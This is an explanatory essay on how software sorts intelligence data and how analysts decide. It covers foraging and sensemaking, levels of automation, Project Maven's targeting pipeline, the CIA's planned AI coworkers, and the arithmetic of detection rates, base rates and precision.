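# Human-machine teaming in intelligence analysis: how machines sort, how people decide, and where the handoff fails

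## What intelligence analysts do and why machines sort for them

Human-machine teaming in intelligence analysis means dividing the work between software and people. The software goes through more images, intercepted messages and reports than any staff could review, and passes a small part of them to analysts. The analysts judge what that material means, and commanders or government officials decide what to do about it.

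Sorting here covers everything a machine does to choose what a person sees, including detecting objects in a picture, filtering messages, matching names against a database, and ranking or summarising documents. Summarising counts because a summary leaves out sentences much as a filter leaves out documents. Sorting also determines what the person never sees. An official can reject a bad report, but can do nothing about one that stayed in the database. It is therefore an open question whether "the machine sorts, the human decides" describes a real division of labour, or whether sorting has already settled part of the decision by the time a person looks at the screen.

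### From collection to decision

Dstl's *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023), a guide from the British defence ministry's research laboratory, defines intelligence analysis as finding out about the world in order to decide what to do next. Practitioners usually draw the work as a cycle. Someone with a decision to make asks a question, and collectors gather material that might answer it. Processing then turns the raw material into something a person can read, for instance by translating a phone call or developing film. Analysts interpret the material and write up a finding for the person who asked, whose reaction shapes the next question.

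Collectors specialise by kind of data. Imagery comes from satellites, aircraft and drones. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) analyses pictures and maps of the earth, and its collection experts direct satellites at particular places, as its then director explained to Congress in *Testimony of VADM Frank D Whitworth*. Intercepts are calls, messages and radio or radar signals that an agency captures in transit. Human reports come from spies. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, defines espionage as officers collecting secret information from foreign agents. Open sources are anything that anyone may read or buy, such as newspapers, social media posts and commercial satellite pictures.

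How an analyst's finding is used depends on who reads it. In a military headquarters, targeting staff use it to identify and locate what to strike, and planning staff use it to draft courses of action, the alternative plans they present to a commander. In a capital, the reader may be a minister or a president. Findings reach these readers through anything from a secure website to a personal briefer, according to *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), which the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, produced with the Australian Strategic Policy Institute.

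Satellite images once had to be physically carried to the people who used them. In 1960, the film from the first successful mission of Corona, an American spy satellite, came down by parachute. An aircraft hooked it in mid-air, and it travelled from Hawaii to Rochester for developing and then to Washington. Six days passed before President Eisenhower saw the pictures, according to NGA's *Small Satellites Big Data*, a 2017 speech by the agency's then director, Robert Cardillo.

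### Foraging and sensemaking

Peter Pirolli and Stuart Card, of the Palo Alto Research Center in California, described the analyst's part of the process as two connected loops, which Pirolli (2006) sets out in *Assisting People to Become Independent Learners in the Analysis of Intelligence*. In the foraging loop, the analyst looks for information, filters it, reads what remains and extracts the useful pieces. In the sensemaking loop, the analyst builds an explanation that fits those pieces and revises it when it doesn't fit. The analyst can move from evidence to a possible explanation, or from an explanation back to the search for a particular piece of evidence.

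In an invented case, a defence minister asks whether a neighbouring army is about to cross the river on the border. The analyst pulls up 900 images, intercepts and reports from the past two weeks, discards most of them at a glance, reads forty, and notices that trucks loaded with pontoon bridges have left their depot. This stage is called foraging. The army could be preparing for an attack or for its yearly flood exercise, and choosing between these explanations is sensemaking. The army would also move field hospitals forward for an attack, but probably not for an exercise. The analyst goes back to foraging, searches the newest images for field hospitals, finds none, and reports that an exercise is more likely.

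Now suppose that an image detector scans the new pictures first and passes on only those in which it finds military vehicles or tents. The army has pitched its hospitals under trees, where the detector finds nothing, so those pictures never reach the analyst. The analyst reasons as before, but "no field hospitals" now means "no field hospitals that the detector recognised", so the analyst's sensemaking relies on an error made in foraging.

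The handoff is the point at which the detector's output becomes the analyst's input. It happens through an interface, which consists of the screens, labels, scores, alerts and database links between the software and the person. In the invented case, the interface lists pictures with vehicles in them but may not show how many pictures the detector passed over. The whole arrangement is a decision-support system, meaning software that informs or recommends but leaves the formal decision to a person.

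Machines entered analysis mainly through foraging. In GovCIO Media's *NGA Eyes Multimodal AI in Next Phase of Geospatial Analysis*, Whitworth describes how NGA uses labels that identify objects in the data to build a model, then runs new data through it to produce "detections that we, as humans, can use". Bredenkamp (2026), a later NGA director, told a House subcommittee in *Testimony of Lt. Gen Michele H. Bredenkamp* that analysts use automatic object detection to triage incoming data, including detection by Maven, the US military's best-known AI programme.

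Help with sensemaking proved harder to build. Pirolli's team wrote software for Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a method from the CIA veteran Richards Heuer in which the analyst compares rival explanations with the evidence in a grid and tries to disprove each one. In the team's test, people using the software considered about as much evidence and came up with about as many hypotheses as people who filled in the grid by hand. Dstl's distinction between puzzles and mysteries may explain some of the difference. New information can settle a puzzle, such as where the tanks are, but no search can find the answer to a mystery, such as what a country's foreign policy will be in ten years.

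### More data than readers

The usual argument for giving foraging to machines is volume. Corona took some 800,000 images in twelve years, fewer than 200 a day. Planet Labs, with 150 satellites, was taking 1.5 million a day when Federal News Network reported on it. Cardillo estimated in 2017 that NGA would need eight million imagery analysts to go through the next twenty years of pictures by hand. Federal News Network gives the agency's estimate as six million. Neither number deserves much weight, because both assume that a person examines every picture. That was never the practice, and when Cardillo was an analyst, a picture that nobody had time for "went into the library".

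Analysts don't have enough hours to watch all the video that sensors collect. A single sensor in one combat theatre collected the equivalent of three full seasons of American professional football every day, according to *Remarks as prepared for Robert Cardillo*. If each game is a three-hour broadcast, that is well over 2,000 hours of video a day, and watching it all would take about 300 people working full eight-hour shifts.

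A memo that the National Security Agency (NSA) released in August 2013, quoted by Engadget (2013), gives rare figures on how much intercepted data is selected for review. According to the memo, the internet then carried 1,826 petabytes a day (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). NSA "touched" 1.6% of that and selected 0.025% of what it touched for review. Those shares multiply to 0.0004% of the world's traffic, ten times the 0.00004% that appears in the memo and in the *Joint Statement* by NSA and ODNI, the office that oversees American intelligence. On the memo's inputs, about seven terabytes a day went to review, still far more than people can read. The 0.025% is the most relevant figure for sorting because it means that NSA selected only one part in 4,000 of the data it touched.

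Intake has grown since. The Cipher Brief's *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform*, an opinion article from May 2026, puts NGA's intake at 70,000 new data points a second in 2023, and Bredenkamp expects the volume to more than triple by fiscal year 2032. The National Reconnaissance Office, which runs America's spy satellites, has added more than 200 in recent years and expects that growth to exceed what human operators can manage (NRO, 2026). Bredenkamp was defending a budget request that included money for AI, and data points do not translate directly into hours of reading, but there is little dispute that the volume is rising.

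Much of analysts' time goes to routine work. Lopez, in *Artificial Intelligence Can Free Imagery Analysts to Focus More on the Unknown*, reports an estimate from Susan Kalweit, then NGA's director of analysis, that analysts may spend up to half their time on familiar activity in places that are already closely watched. Machines can do some of this work very quickly. By Cardillo's account, an analyst would have needed five hours to trace the coastline of one river delta, and the program Beachfront did it in under six minutes. In ten interviews in Pirolli's report, analysts describe time pressure, a heavy workload, constant judgements about which information to trust, and pressure not to miss anything.

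### Sorting before AI

Someone has always had to sort intelligence, because nobody could read all of it. The National Academies' *A Decadal Survey of the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (2019) compares the traditional routine with a predicted machine-assisted one. Traditionally, the analyst sets up searches, filters the results by a personal strategy and reads what is left. In the machine-assisted routine, a recommender system learns from the searches and ratings of many analysts and shows each of them items they didn't ask for. Most items go unread in both routines. SCSP argues that an analyst who collates evidence by hand can easily miss the one item that contradicts the main argument. Analysts then filter again for the officials they report to, leaving out detail that those busy readers don't need.

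Machine sorting is also much older than today's AI. IBM built the Harvest computer for NSA, which used it from 1962 to 1976, according to the agency's history. An article on i360Gov describes a 1960s efficiency report on one run in which Harvest scanned more than seven million messages for any of 7,000 words or phrases. The run took 3 hours 50 minutes, or about 500 messages a second. This kind of keyword search misses relevant messages that contain none of the terms.

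Whoever chose the terms decided which messages mattered before any analyst opened one, and that decision was sometimes grave. The Church Committee, the US Senate inquiry of the 1970s into the intelligence agencies, found that from the early 1960s until 1973 the NSA put the names of certain American citizens on a "watch list", and that their intercepted messages went to the FBI, the CIA and other agencies.

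### The argument over Becker's computer

*The Computer*, Becker's 1960 article in *Studies in Intelligence*, considered what computers might do for the profession. It described a central library that took in about 1,500 documents a day, and NSA experiments in which a machine compared incoming text with an analyst's "profile" of chosen words and flagged the matches. Other programs made abstracts by counting words and printing the four or five sentences richest in significant ones. Becker expected computers to succeed first with files such as those used for name checks, where the entries are unambiguous, because indexing documents by subject was much harder.

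Becker called computers "extensions of human skills" and insisted that the machine "does not 'think'". His article also gives an early example of machines sorting and people deciding. In SAGE, an American air-defence network, the computer did most of the routine data processing while people made the more important decisions about threats and tactics. But Becker noted that agents' reports and written estimates would have to be in digital form to appear on a commander's display beside the radar data. Otherwise, even accurate reports would probably arrive after the decision to act.

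*We Have Been Here Before* (Malphurs, 2026) revisits Becker's 1960 article in the same journal. Malphurs, a senior CIA analyst, had an AI model rewrite the article with "AI" in place of "computer" and as few other changes as possible. The passages on matching reports to analysts' profiles, on retraining staff and on the fear of machines "taking over" still read plausibly. Becker's sentence about the machine not thinking was a plain description in 1960 but is now a disputed claim. Malphurs concludes that many of the hardest questions are more about the institution than the machine, such as who trains the users, who checks the output and whose work changes.

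The exercise compares texts, so it cannot measure how well current systems sort. The machines also differ in a way that is important for oversight. Becker's machine followed "a predetermined set of operations", and a supervisor could have printed and read Harvest's 7,000 terms. An image detector learns its criteria from examples, so no such list exists. Chris Scolese, director of the NRO, said in May 2026 that his agency has to be able to look inside the "black box" and understand how a model reached its prediction.

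Machines have also moved beyond foraging. Sherman Kent, a founder of American intelligence analysis, held in 1980 that "the game still swings on the educated, thoughtful man, not on gadgetry". Gartin (2019), in *The Future of Analysis*, thought that view seemed ever more distant and pictured an analyst of 2030 supplying theory and structure while AI sifted the data and synthesised the results. Pfaff (2026), in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, writes that generative AI, the kind that produces text, is already changing how analysts think and make sense of the world. Malphurs, who used such a system to draft the article on Becker, found it strongest at preparatory and comparative work and weakest at deciding "what matters, what should be omitted". Malphurs was judging AI as a writing aid, but a system that condenses forty reports into one page has to make the same choice.

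## How the work is divided between machine and analyst

### Fitts's list

The best-known scheme for dividing work between people and machines comes from air traffic control. In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, Fitts, Frick and colleagues (1951) listed what people and machines each did better, as a first step towards assigning tasks in future cockpits and control rooms.

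| People were better at | Machines were better at |
|---|---|
| detecting very faint light or sound | responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly |
| perceiving patterns of light or sound | repetitive, routine work |
| improvising and changing procedure | storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| storing a great deal for years and recalling the relevant part | deductive reasoning, including calculation |
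| inductive reasoning | doing many different things at once |
| judgement | |

By this list, people should have kept the job of looking through pictures. Fitts and colleagues pointed out that drivers recognise their own cars in any light, from any angle and under any amount of dust, and that engineers had built no instrument that versatile. Image detectors now recognise vehicles under similar conditions, having learned from labelled examples by a kind of induction. The 1951 report had warned that nobody could foresee what engineers would build. A division of labour based on the list therefore has to change whenever machines' abilities change. Officials still leave judgement to people, and it was the vaguest item on the list. Fitts and colleagues called it a "nebulous" ability and thought it consisted largely of recalling similar cases at the right moment.

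The report's warning about monitoring matters more for today's systems than its list does. When software sorts and a person checks the output, the person becomes a monitor, and the psychologists thought people were bad at that. In long quiet stretches they grow bored and inattentive, and sometimes fall asleep. They can't take over sensibly in an emergency unless they have been following the situation. Fitts and colleagues preferred to have machines check people, as automatic railway equipment already did to prevent collisions. They wanted researchers to test this idea, and the chairman of the committee that submitted the report expected some readers to dispute it.

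### Stages and levels

A list of abilities doesn't show how to split up a single task. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. In the invented case of the army at the river, the first stage is gathering pictures and picking out those that show vehicles. The second is inferring that the bridging trucks have left their depot and may be heading for the border. The third is choosing between reinforcing the border and waiting, and the fourth is moving the troops.

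Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. For the third stage, Parasuraman and colleagues used a ten-level scale that goes back to work by Sheridan and William Verplank in the 1970s:

1. The computer offers no help.
2. It offers a complete set of alternatives.
3. It narrows them down to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
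7. It acts, and always informs the person afterwards.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if its own rules call for it.
10. It chooses and acts without regard to the person.

On this scheme, "the machine sorts, the human decides" means heavy automation in the first two stages, level 4 or lower in the third, and no action in the fourth until a person orders it. Errors in one stage carry over to the next, as with the missed field hospitals in the river case. Even at level 2, the computer's set of alternatives is complete only for the information that the earlier stages passed on.

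How much data reaches the analyst depends on the kind of automation in the first stage. Parasuraman and colleagues distinguished highlighting, which marks part of the incoming data and leaves the rest in view, from filtering, which may hide the rest. They also warned that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". An analyst who used to search pictures and now confirms labels, for example, is doing a different job.

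The ten levels look more exact than they are. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken them more seriously than expected. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people work with automation, agree with fellow researcher Kaber that such models may not describe what operators do in complex real systems. The scheme is more useful for identifying what a machine has taken over than for predicting how people will respond.

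### The Maven Smart System

Project Maven began in the first stage, with software that sorted drone footage from the Middle East for possible militant hideouts, according to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026). Bob Work, then US deputy defence secretary, had set up the team in 2017 under a Marine colonel, Drew Cukor, to bring AI into military operations. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data-analysis company Palantir became the main contractor.

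Cukor also wanted to connect intelligence more closely with operations. The project tried this with the 18th Airborne Corps, an army formation that deploys at short notice. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the corps and its contractors developed the Maven Smart System through exercises called Scarlet Dragon, in 90-day cycles of building and testing. The shift towards artillery caused friction, partly because the intelligence community had other plans for the money. "Maven" still refers to the whole programme, including its image-recognition models, while the Maven Smart System is the software through which most users see the results.

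In May 2024, a $480 million contract expanded access to that software from a limited group of testers to thousands of users at five of the military's major commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). A Pentagon official said it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, after the war with Iran had begun (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In October the Marine Corps opened it to every unit, including the reserves (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*), and by November the Coast Guard was pursuing it too (Harper, 2026, *Coast Guard’s updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*). Its uses have also spread to logistics, readiness and budgeting (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*).

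Much of what the public knows about how Maven works comes from *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. It draws on demonstrations, a book by the journalist Katrina Manson and unpublished Palantir documents. The system takes in data that includes drone video, satellite and radar images, intercepted signals and written reports. The version at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. According to Terrill, officials told reporters that the system processes about six million pages of text a day. At two minutes a page, 25,000 people would need a full eight-hour day to read that much.

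The next step is detection, in which image-recognition models search the pictures and video for objects of interest and draw a yellow box on the user's screen around each possible target. The models can also count vehicles or people. Analysts are supposed to check the labels, and in the Scarlet Dragon version they could choose which algorithms to run. If an analyst is already watching the video, the box highlights part of what they see. But in Iraq and Afghanistan, some drones filmed around the clock and nobody reviewed the footage. A detector running on video like that is a filter in practice, because people look only where it has drawn a box.

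The software then puts the detections and the positions of friendly forces on one map. Analysts previously consulted several unconnected systems and sometimes worked from printouts. Cukor recalled spending 97% of the time gathering the data and 3% analysing it. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that Maven had replaced eight or nine systems. By September the count was "six, eight, ten", according to Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*.

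Once the machine has gathered and arranged information, the next step is target nomination, in which the software proposes things to attack. Klare reports that commanders can have it list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. It gained this ability after Palantir added Claude, Anthropic's language model, in late 2024. In 2026 the Pentagon barred Anthropic's products and turned to other suppliers, after the company refused to drop its limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) treats intelligence processing and target nomination as separate uses of AI, because an objection to one doesn't always apply to the other. Both a detection and a nomination can be wrong about what is on the ground, but a nomination can also be wrong about whether the thing is worth attacking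 or lawful to attack.

For each target, another algorithm ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it. In the Pentagon's demonstrations, the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The system can also propose a course of action, including the direction of attack and the munitions. A person then picks an option, and the software sends the request up the chain of command for approval. After the strike, the system can go through the damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes.

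The slogan fits the 2017 project well enough. The 2026 system also ranks targets and weapons, which is third-stage work at about level 3 or 4. A person still gives the order, but usually by choosing from a list the software has already ranked.

### Twenty people and two thousand

Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University, wrote that the 18th Airborne Corps had used Maven to match the performance of the time-critical targeting cell in the 2003 Iraq war. That cell was reputed to be the most efficient in American military history. The corps had about 20 people in its cell, while the one in Iraq "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members". CSIS calls this comparison the most striking public measure of Maven's productivity.

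Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one exercise in June 2023. The team was studying how the army had managed to build the software and deliberately left out operational details, so the brief doesn't define "performance". It could mean the number of targets handled, the time each one took or the share correctly identified, and one of these can improve while another gets worse. The two headcounts may not cover the same kinds of staff either. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin describe the 2,000 as support staff, whereas the 20 appear to leave out the company engineers who worked beside the soldiers. At least 21 companies took part in the development. The corps was also shooting at practice targets, and besides Maven, its cell could draw on two decades of improvements in sensors and computers.

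Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite Probasco for the statement that the corps cut the time needed for accurate targeting by a factor of 100, but Probasco's numbers show a hundredfold difference in staff, not in time. The Ukrainian outlet Hvylya, citing *The Economist*, reports that Joe O'Callaghan, the now retired colonel who led the work at the corps, said staff could plan an operation on the scale of the Iraq war with a tenth of the manpower. That ratio is much smaller, but planning a war and running a targeting cell are different jobs, so both ratios could be right.

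Manson's book also cites an unnamed NGA official's estimate that image recognition made targeting ten times faster and that language models made it another five times faster. Maven seems to save a great deal of labour. But none of these figures shows whether its users chose the right targets, and the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on its performance in the Iran war (Al-Monitor, 2026).

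According to Probasco, Army leaders hoped to go further and have firing units make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose and which to dismiss. If a cell of 20 shared those decisions equally, each person would have 72 seconds per target. That may be plenty for a tank in an open field, but it is very little for a building whose use may have changed since somebody last described it.

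### The CIA's AI coworkers

The CIA plans a similar division for written analysis. In a speech on 9 April 2026, its deputy director, Michael Ellis, described AI "coworkers" that will be built into the agency's analysis software, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*. They will triage incoming material and flag trends for analysts to review. They will help draft key judgements, edit for clarity and compare drafts with the agency's tradecraft standards, the rules for sound analysis. Ellis expects them in all the agency's analytic platforms within two years.

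Ellis promised that the software "won't do the thinking for our analysts". That is hard to accept as it stands when the software drafts key judgements, which are an assessment's main conclusions and may be all a busy official reads. Ellis's description would cover two different uses. In one, the analyst has already reached a conclusion and asks the software to word it, so the thinking is the analyst's. In the other, the software reads the reports and offers a draft, so it has done work in all of the first three stages and the analyst starts from its answer.

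In the tradecraft check, by contrast, the machine reviews the analyst's work. Fitts and colleagues recommended this arrangement in 1951, and it leaves the analyst with the active part of the job.

Ellis also said that the CIA had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Defense One does not say how far people took part. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) says that nobody was involved in the writing and that the report "may be" the first of its kind. Neither account gives the report's subject or readers, or says whether an analyst checked it. Without those details, the example shows little about who exercised judgement. A routine digest of foreign broadcasts would be a much smaller step than an estimate of a rival government's intentions.

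Ellis expects that within a decade the agency will treat AI as an "autonomous mission partner" and officers will manage teams of AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own. The officers would assign work and review the results, which brings back the problem of monitoring, though perhaps in a milder form. A manager who sets tasks and asks questions is more active than someone watching a quiet screen, and Fitts and colleagues thought activity would keep people alert. But the manager will not have read the underlying reports, so will be poorly placed to notice that an agent has misread one.

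### Whether judgement stays human

Pfaff, of the National Intelligence University, argues that generative AI affects analysts' thinking while the software is doing its part, whereas Ellis's promise assumes that the thinking begins afterward. Earlier technology, such as better sensors and faster computers, mostly gave analysts more data, and they still did the reasoning. A language model can propose hypotheses, summarize the evidence and build an argument, so it influences how the analyst frames the problem and which options are discussed. Pfaff compares this to the influence of human colleagues, who rarely hand over a finished conclusion but do change what everyone is thinking about. Unlike a colleague, the model can influence the reasoning again and again, for every analyst who uses it.

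Suppose that the analyst in the river case asks a language model what could explain the missing bridging trucks. The model gives two explanations, an attack and the yearly flood exercise, along with sensible tests for telling them apart. The analyst runs the tests carefully and concludes that an exercise is more likely. The analyst never considers a third possibility, that the neighbouring government wanted the trucks to be seen moving, to put pressure on its rival before border talks. The analyst made every judgement in the final report, but the model's answer determined which explanations the analyst considered.

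Pfaff expects several things to make this worse. Machine-written text sounds authoritative, so analysts may give it too much weight, especially when short of time. Models may also steer different analysts towards the same mainstream interpretation. Junior analysts may have fewer of the conversations with mentors that teach them to judge for themselves. Pfaff writes that the analyst eventually stops being the only person making sense of the evidence and becomes an "arbiter" of what the machine produces.

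This is an argument rather than an experimental finding, and one part of it is weak. Pfaff maintains that AI cannot think, partly on the basis of a language model's response that it cannot generate new knowledge. A model's description of itself is poor evidence for or against that claim. However, the point about framing doesn't depend on whether AI can think, since even a printed checklist can frame a problem.

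Older psychology research provides better support. Wood and colleagues list framing effects among the basic problems of decision-support systems, citing 1981 work by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In the best-known experiment, participants chose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. When told that the sure option would save 200 of them, 72% chose it, but 22% did when told that 400 would die under the same option. The participants made the decision themselves, yet the wording changed which option most of them chose. The experiment varied only the wording of two options, so it is at most indirect evidence for Pfaff's larger claim about whole problems.

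Officials and developers reply that people set the requirements, can question the data and sign the product. The first point is true and important. A minister or commander decides what the agency should find out, and users can turn that into instructions for the software. Palantir's MetaConstellation, another system for combining data from many sensors, sends an alert when user-defined conditions are met, according to the company's description in Wood and colleagues. But the alert depends on the machine recognising what it was told to look for. And if analysts use a language model to help write the requirements, the framing problem moves to an earlier step.

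Palantir also says that users can question the system in ordinary language, for instance to find out more about a recommendation. This mainly helps analysts who already suspect that something is missing, and the answer comes through the same software as the recommendation. To check independently, an analyst would have to go back to the original pictures and reports, which is the work the machine was meant to spare them.

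The remaining human task is to sign off on the result. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, described the AI tools used against Iran as a way to sift data so that leaders can "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". CSIS likewise writes that Maven can speed up targeting without loss of rigour or judgement, but cites no measurement of either. A signature shows who is responsible but not how much the signer knew, and Nilza Amaral of the British think tank Chatham House worries that approval could become a formality. Kahn and colleagues place the fault mainly with people rather than the software, unless an organisation's procedures tell staff to follow recommendations without critical thought. A target of 72 seconds per decision could have much the same effect as a written instruction to do so.

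The best evidence for the officials' side comes from the Scarlet Dragon exercises. Soldiers noticed that changing weather had made an algorithm less accurate and worked with the developers to improve it. Operators also switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy fall. They could use their own judgement about the machine because its mistakes were visible. Anyone looking at the picture can see that a detector has labelled a barn as a missile launcher, but nothing on the screen indicates that it has missed a launcher or that a language model has left out an explanation.

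## How machines sort data and what falls below the cut-off

Software can save analysts time by "filtering out the irrelevant information", in the words of Anna Knack of Britain's Alan Turing Institute (quoted by UKAuthority), but it also loses some relevant information in the process. How much it loses depends on how it detects objects or topics, matches them to known people or places, combines the sources, scores and ranks the results, and then cuts the list. Real systems merge or reorder some of these steps, but each step can only work on what the earlier ones passed on.

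### Detecting

Object detection was the core function of Project Maven, according to SCSP's *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026), and satellite companies now sell it. The ship detector in Planet's *Technical Specification* estimates, pixel by pixel, where a satellite image is likely to show a vessel. It then draws a box around each likely vessel, estimates its length, width and heading, and attaches a confidence score between 0 and 1. In the company's own test, 89% of the detections were real vessels, and the software found 84% of the vessels, so it missed about one in six. Those rates apply only to vessels longer than 25 metres in open water, which excludes speedboats and ships in harbour. The basic version delivers the boxes without the images, so a customer who has no other imagery can't look for ships the software missed.

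Identifying the object is a separate problem. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026), from the Dutch research organisation TNO, tested a general-purpose image model on 289 pictures of vehicles cut from three videos from Ukraine. The model classified the vehicle correctly in 81% of the pictures from one video, 88% from another and 45% from the third, depending on the quality of the footage. The team was studying how to diagnose such errors rather than trying to build the best classifier. Anyone who had tested the model on only the two good videos would have greatly overestimated its accuracy on the third.

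Software that looks for a topic in text can also raise false alarms or miss relevant text, and the two error rates can be very different. Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, tested how well a small language model picked out remote jobs among 35,618 LinkedIn postings. The model wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the other jobs, but it missed 55% of the remote ones. It caught short postings that mentioned remote work near the top and tended to miss long ones that mentioned it once. A larger model might do better, but intelligence reports can also be long, and the sentence that matters may come near the end.

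### Matching

Matching software compares an item, such as a face, a name or a phone number, with records in a database and returns a list of candidates, each with a similarity score. It can link the item to the wrong record or fail to link it to the right one.

Some of the best published figures come from the face-matching software that British police use to search the Police National Database, which the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) calls a "national intelligence system". In tests reported in the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches for people who were in a database of 180,000 pictures. But a ranked list always has someone at the top, even when the person sought isn't in the database. To prevent such false matches, the police have to set a minimum similarity score, which also excludes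 some correct matches.

With that cut-off at 0.80, 2.7% of searches for people who were not in the database still produced a false match. The rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.1% for white women. The laboratory also used mostly good-quality photographs, whereas police submit stills from security cameras and doorbells. Police also search about 19 million pictures, which include many more lookalikes than the laboratory's 180,000.

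### Fusing

Fusing combines detections and matches from several sources into one record of an object or event. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes how cyber defence teams do this with security alerts. An intrusion may show up as an odd email, then an unusual login, then a large data transfer, each of which might look harmless alone. If the software fails to connect them, all three can fall below the cut-off, although together they would have been well above it. Software that connects events too readily produces a convincing story about unrelated ones.

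Several detectors may also look for the same thing. Suppose that there are three, with detection rates d₁, d₂ and d₃ (the shares of relevant items that each one flags), and that the system raises an alert when any of them does. If their errors are independent, the system misses only what all three miss:

combined detection rate = 1 − (1 − d₁) × (1 − d₂) × (1 − d₃)

The same formula applies to false alarms, so they accumulate too. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi, 2026) gives an invented example in which one detector finds 62% of attacks, two find 89% and three find 95%. Each detector wrongly flags 5% of harmless events, and the three together flag 14%. If the system waited for all three to agree, false alarms would fall to about 0.01%, but it would find only 24% of attacks.

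Assuming that detectors fail independently is optimistic, as Aljumaily and colleagues acknowledge. An attacker who gets past one detector may be more likely to get past the next. In the invented river case, a second camera would miss the field hospitals as the first did, because both would capture only treetops.

### Scoring, ranking and cutting

The software then gives each item a score. In cyber defence, according to Ndichu and colleagues, the score may combine the severity of the alert, the importance of the computer involved, the user's past behaviour, matches with known threats and the timing. Poor records make the score unreliable. If nobody has recorded that a server runs the payroll, an alert about that server will rank too low. Some systems also learn from analysts' past decisions, so the kinds of alert analysts used to dismiss tend to get low scores.

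Items are ranked by score, and the operator decides where the list ends by setting a minimum score or a maximum number of items. The police software allows both. On a busy day, a minimum score lets through more items than anyone can read, while a maximum number excludes items that would have made the list on a quiet day. If a language model then summarises the remaining items, the summary leaves out still more.

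### One million items

Four quantities describe how well a system sorts:

- base rate = relevant items ÷ all items
- detection rate = relevant items flagged ÷ all relevant items
- false-alarm rate = irrelevant items flagged ÷ all irrelevant items
- precision = relevant items flagged ÷ all items flagged

Suppose an agency collects 1,000,000 items, of which 100 are relevant. Its software flags 90% of the relevant items and 1% of the irrelevant ones.

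| | Relevant | Irrelevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 10,089 flagged items, 90 are relevant, a precision of about 0.9%. An analyst has to read an average of 112 flagged items to find a relevant one, compared with 10,000 items without the machine. Nobody reads the 989,911 unflagged items, which include ten relevant ones.

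Overall accuracy is a useless measure here. The software classifies 99% of items correctly, but a program that flagged nothing would be right 99.99% of the time.

Precision is so low because irrelevant items outnumber relevant ones by 9,999 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces a large pile of false alarms. If b is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then:

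precision = (b × d) ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

People who hear "90% detection, 1% false alarms" and expect most flags to be right commit the base-rate fallacy. The example's base rate is realistic for at least one field. Ndichu and colleagues cite measurements from a large security operations centre, where only about 0.01% of daily alerts related to real attacks.

Precision can be high, though. The survey also covers a 2021 alert-screening system, built by survey co-author Tao Ban and colleagues, that had a false-alarm rate of 0.001% on the most critical alerts at one organisation. At the example's base rate, that would give a precision of about 91%. London's police, who scan faces in the street for people on a watchlist, achieved even higher precision in 2024–25. According to POST, the British Parliament's science and technology office, 2,067 of their 2,077 alerts were correct, and the false-alarm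 rate was 0.0003%. These figures don't include wanted people who walked past a camera without triggering an alert.

Precision also changes when the base rate does, even if the software stays the same. If war broke out and 10,000 of the million items were relevant, precision would rise from 0.9% to 48%. The system would miss 1,000 relevant items instead of ten, but analysts would probably think it had improved.

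### Moving the cut-off

The agency could lower the cut-off to catch more of the missing items, but more irrelevant items would also pass. How many more depends on how well the scores separate relevant items from irrelevant ones. Suppose each group's scores form a bell curve, as Aljumaily and colleagues assume for their detectors, and the two curves have the same width. If the curves' centres are 3.6 standard deviations apart, one cut-off gives the rates in the example, and a stricter or looser one gives the results below.

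| Cut-off | Relevant items found | Relevant items missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter | 70 | 30 | 1,000 | 6.5% |
| As in the example | 90 | 10 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Looser | 99 | 1 | 99,990 | 0.1% |

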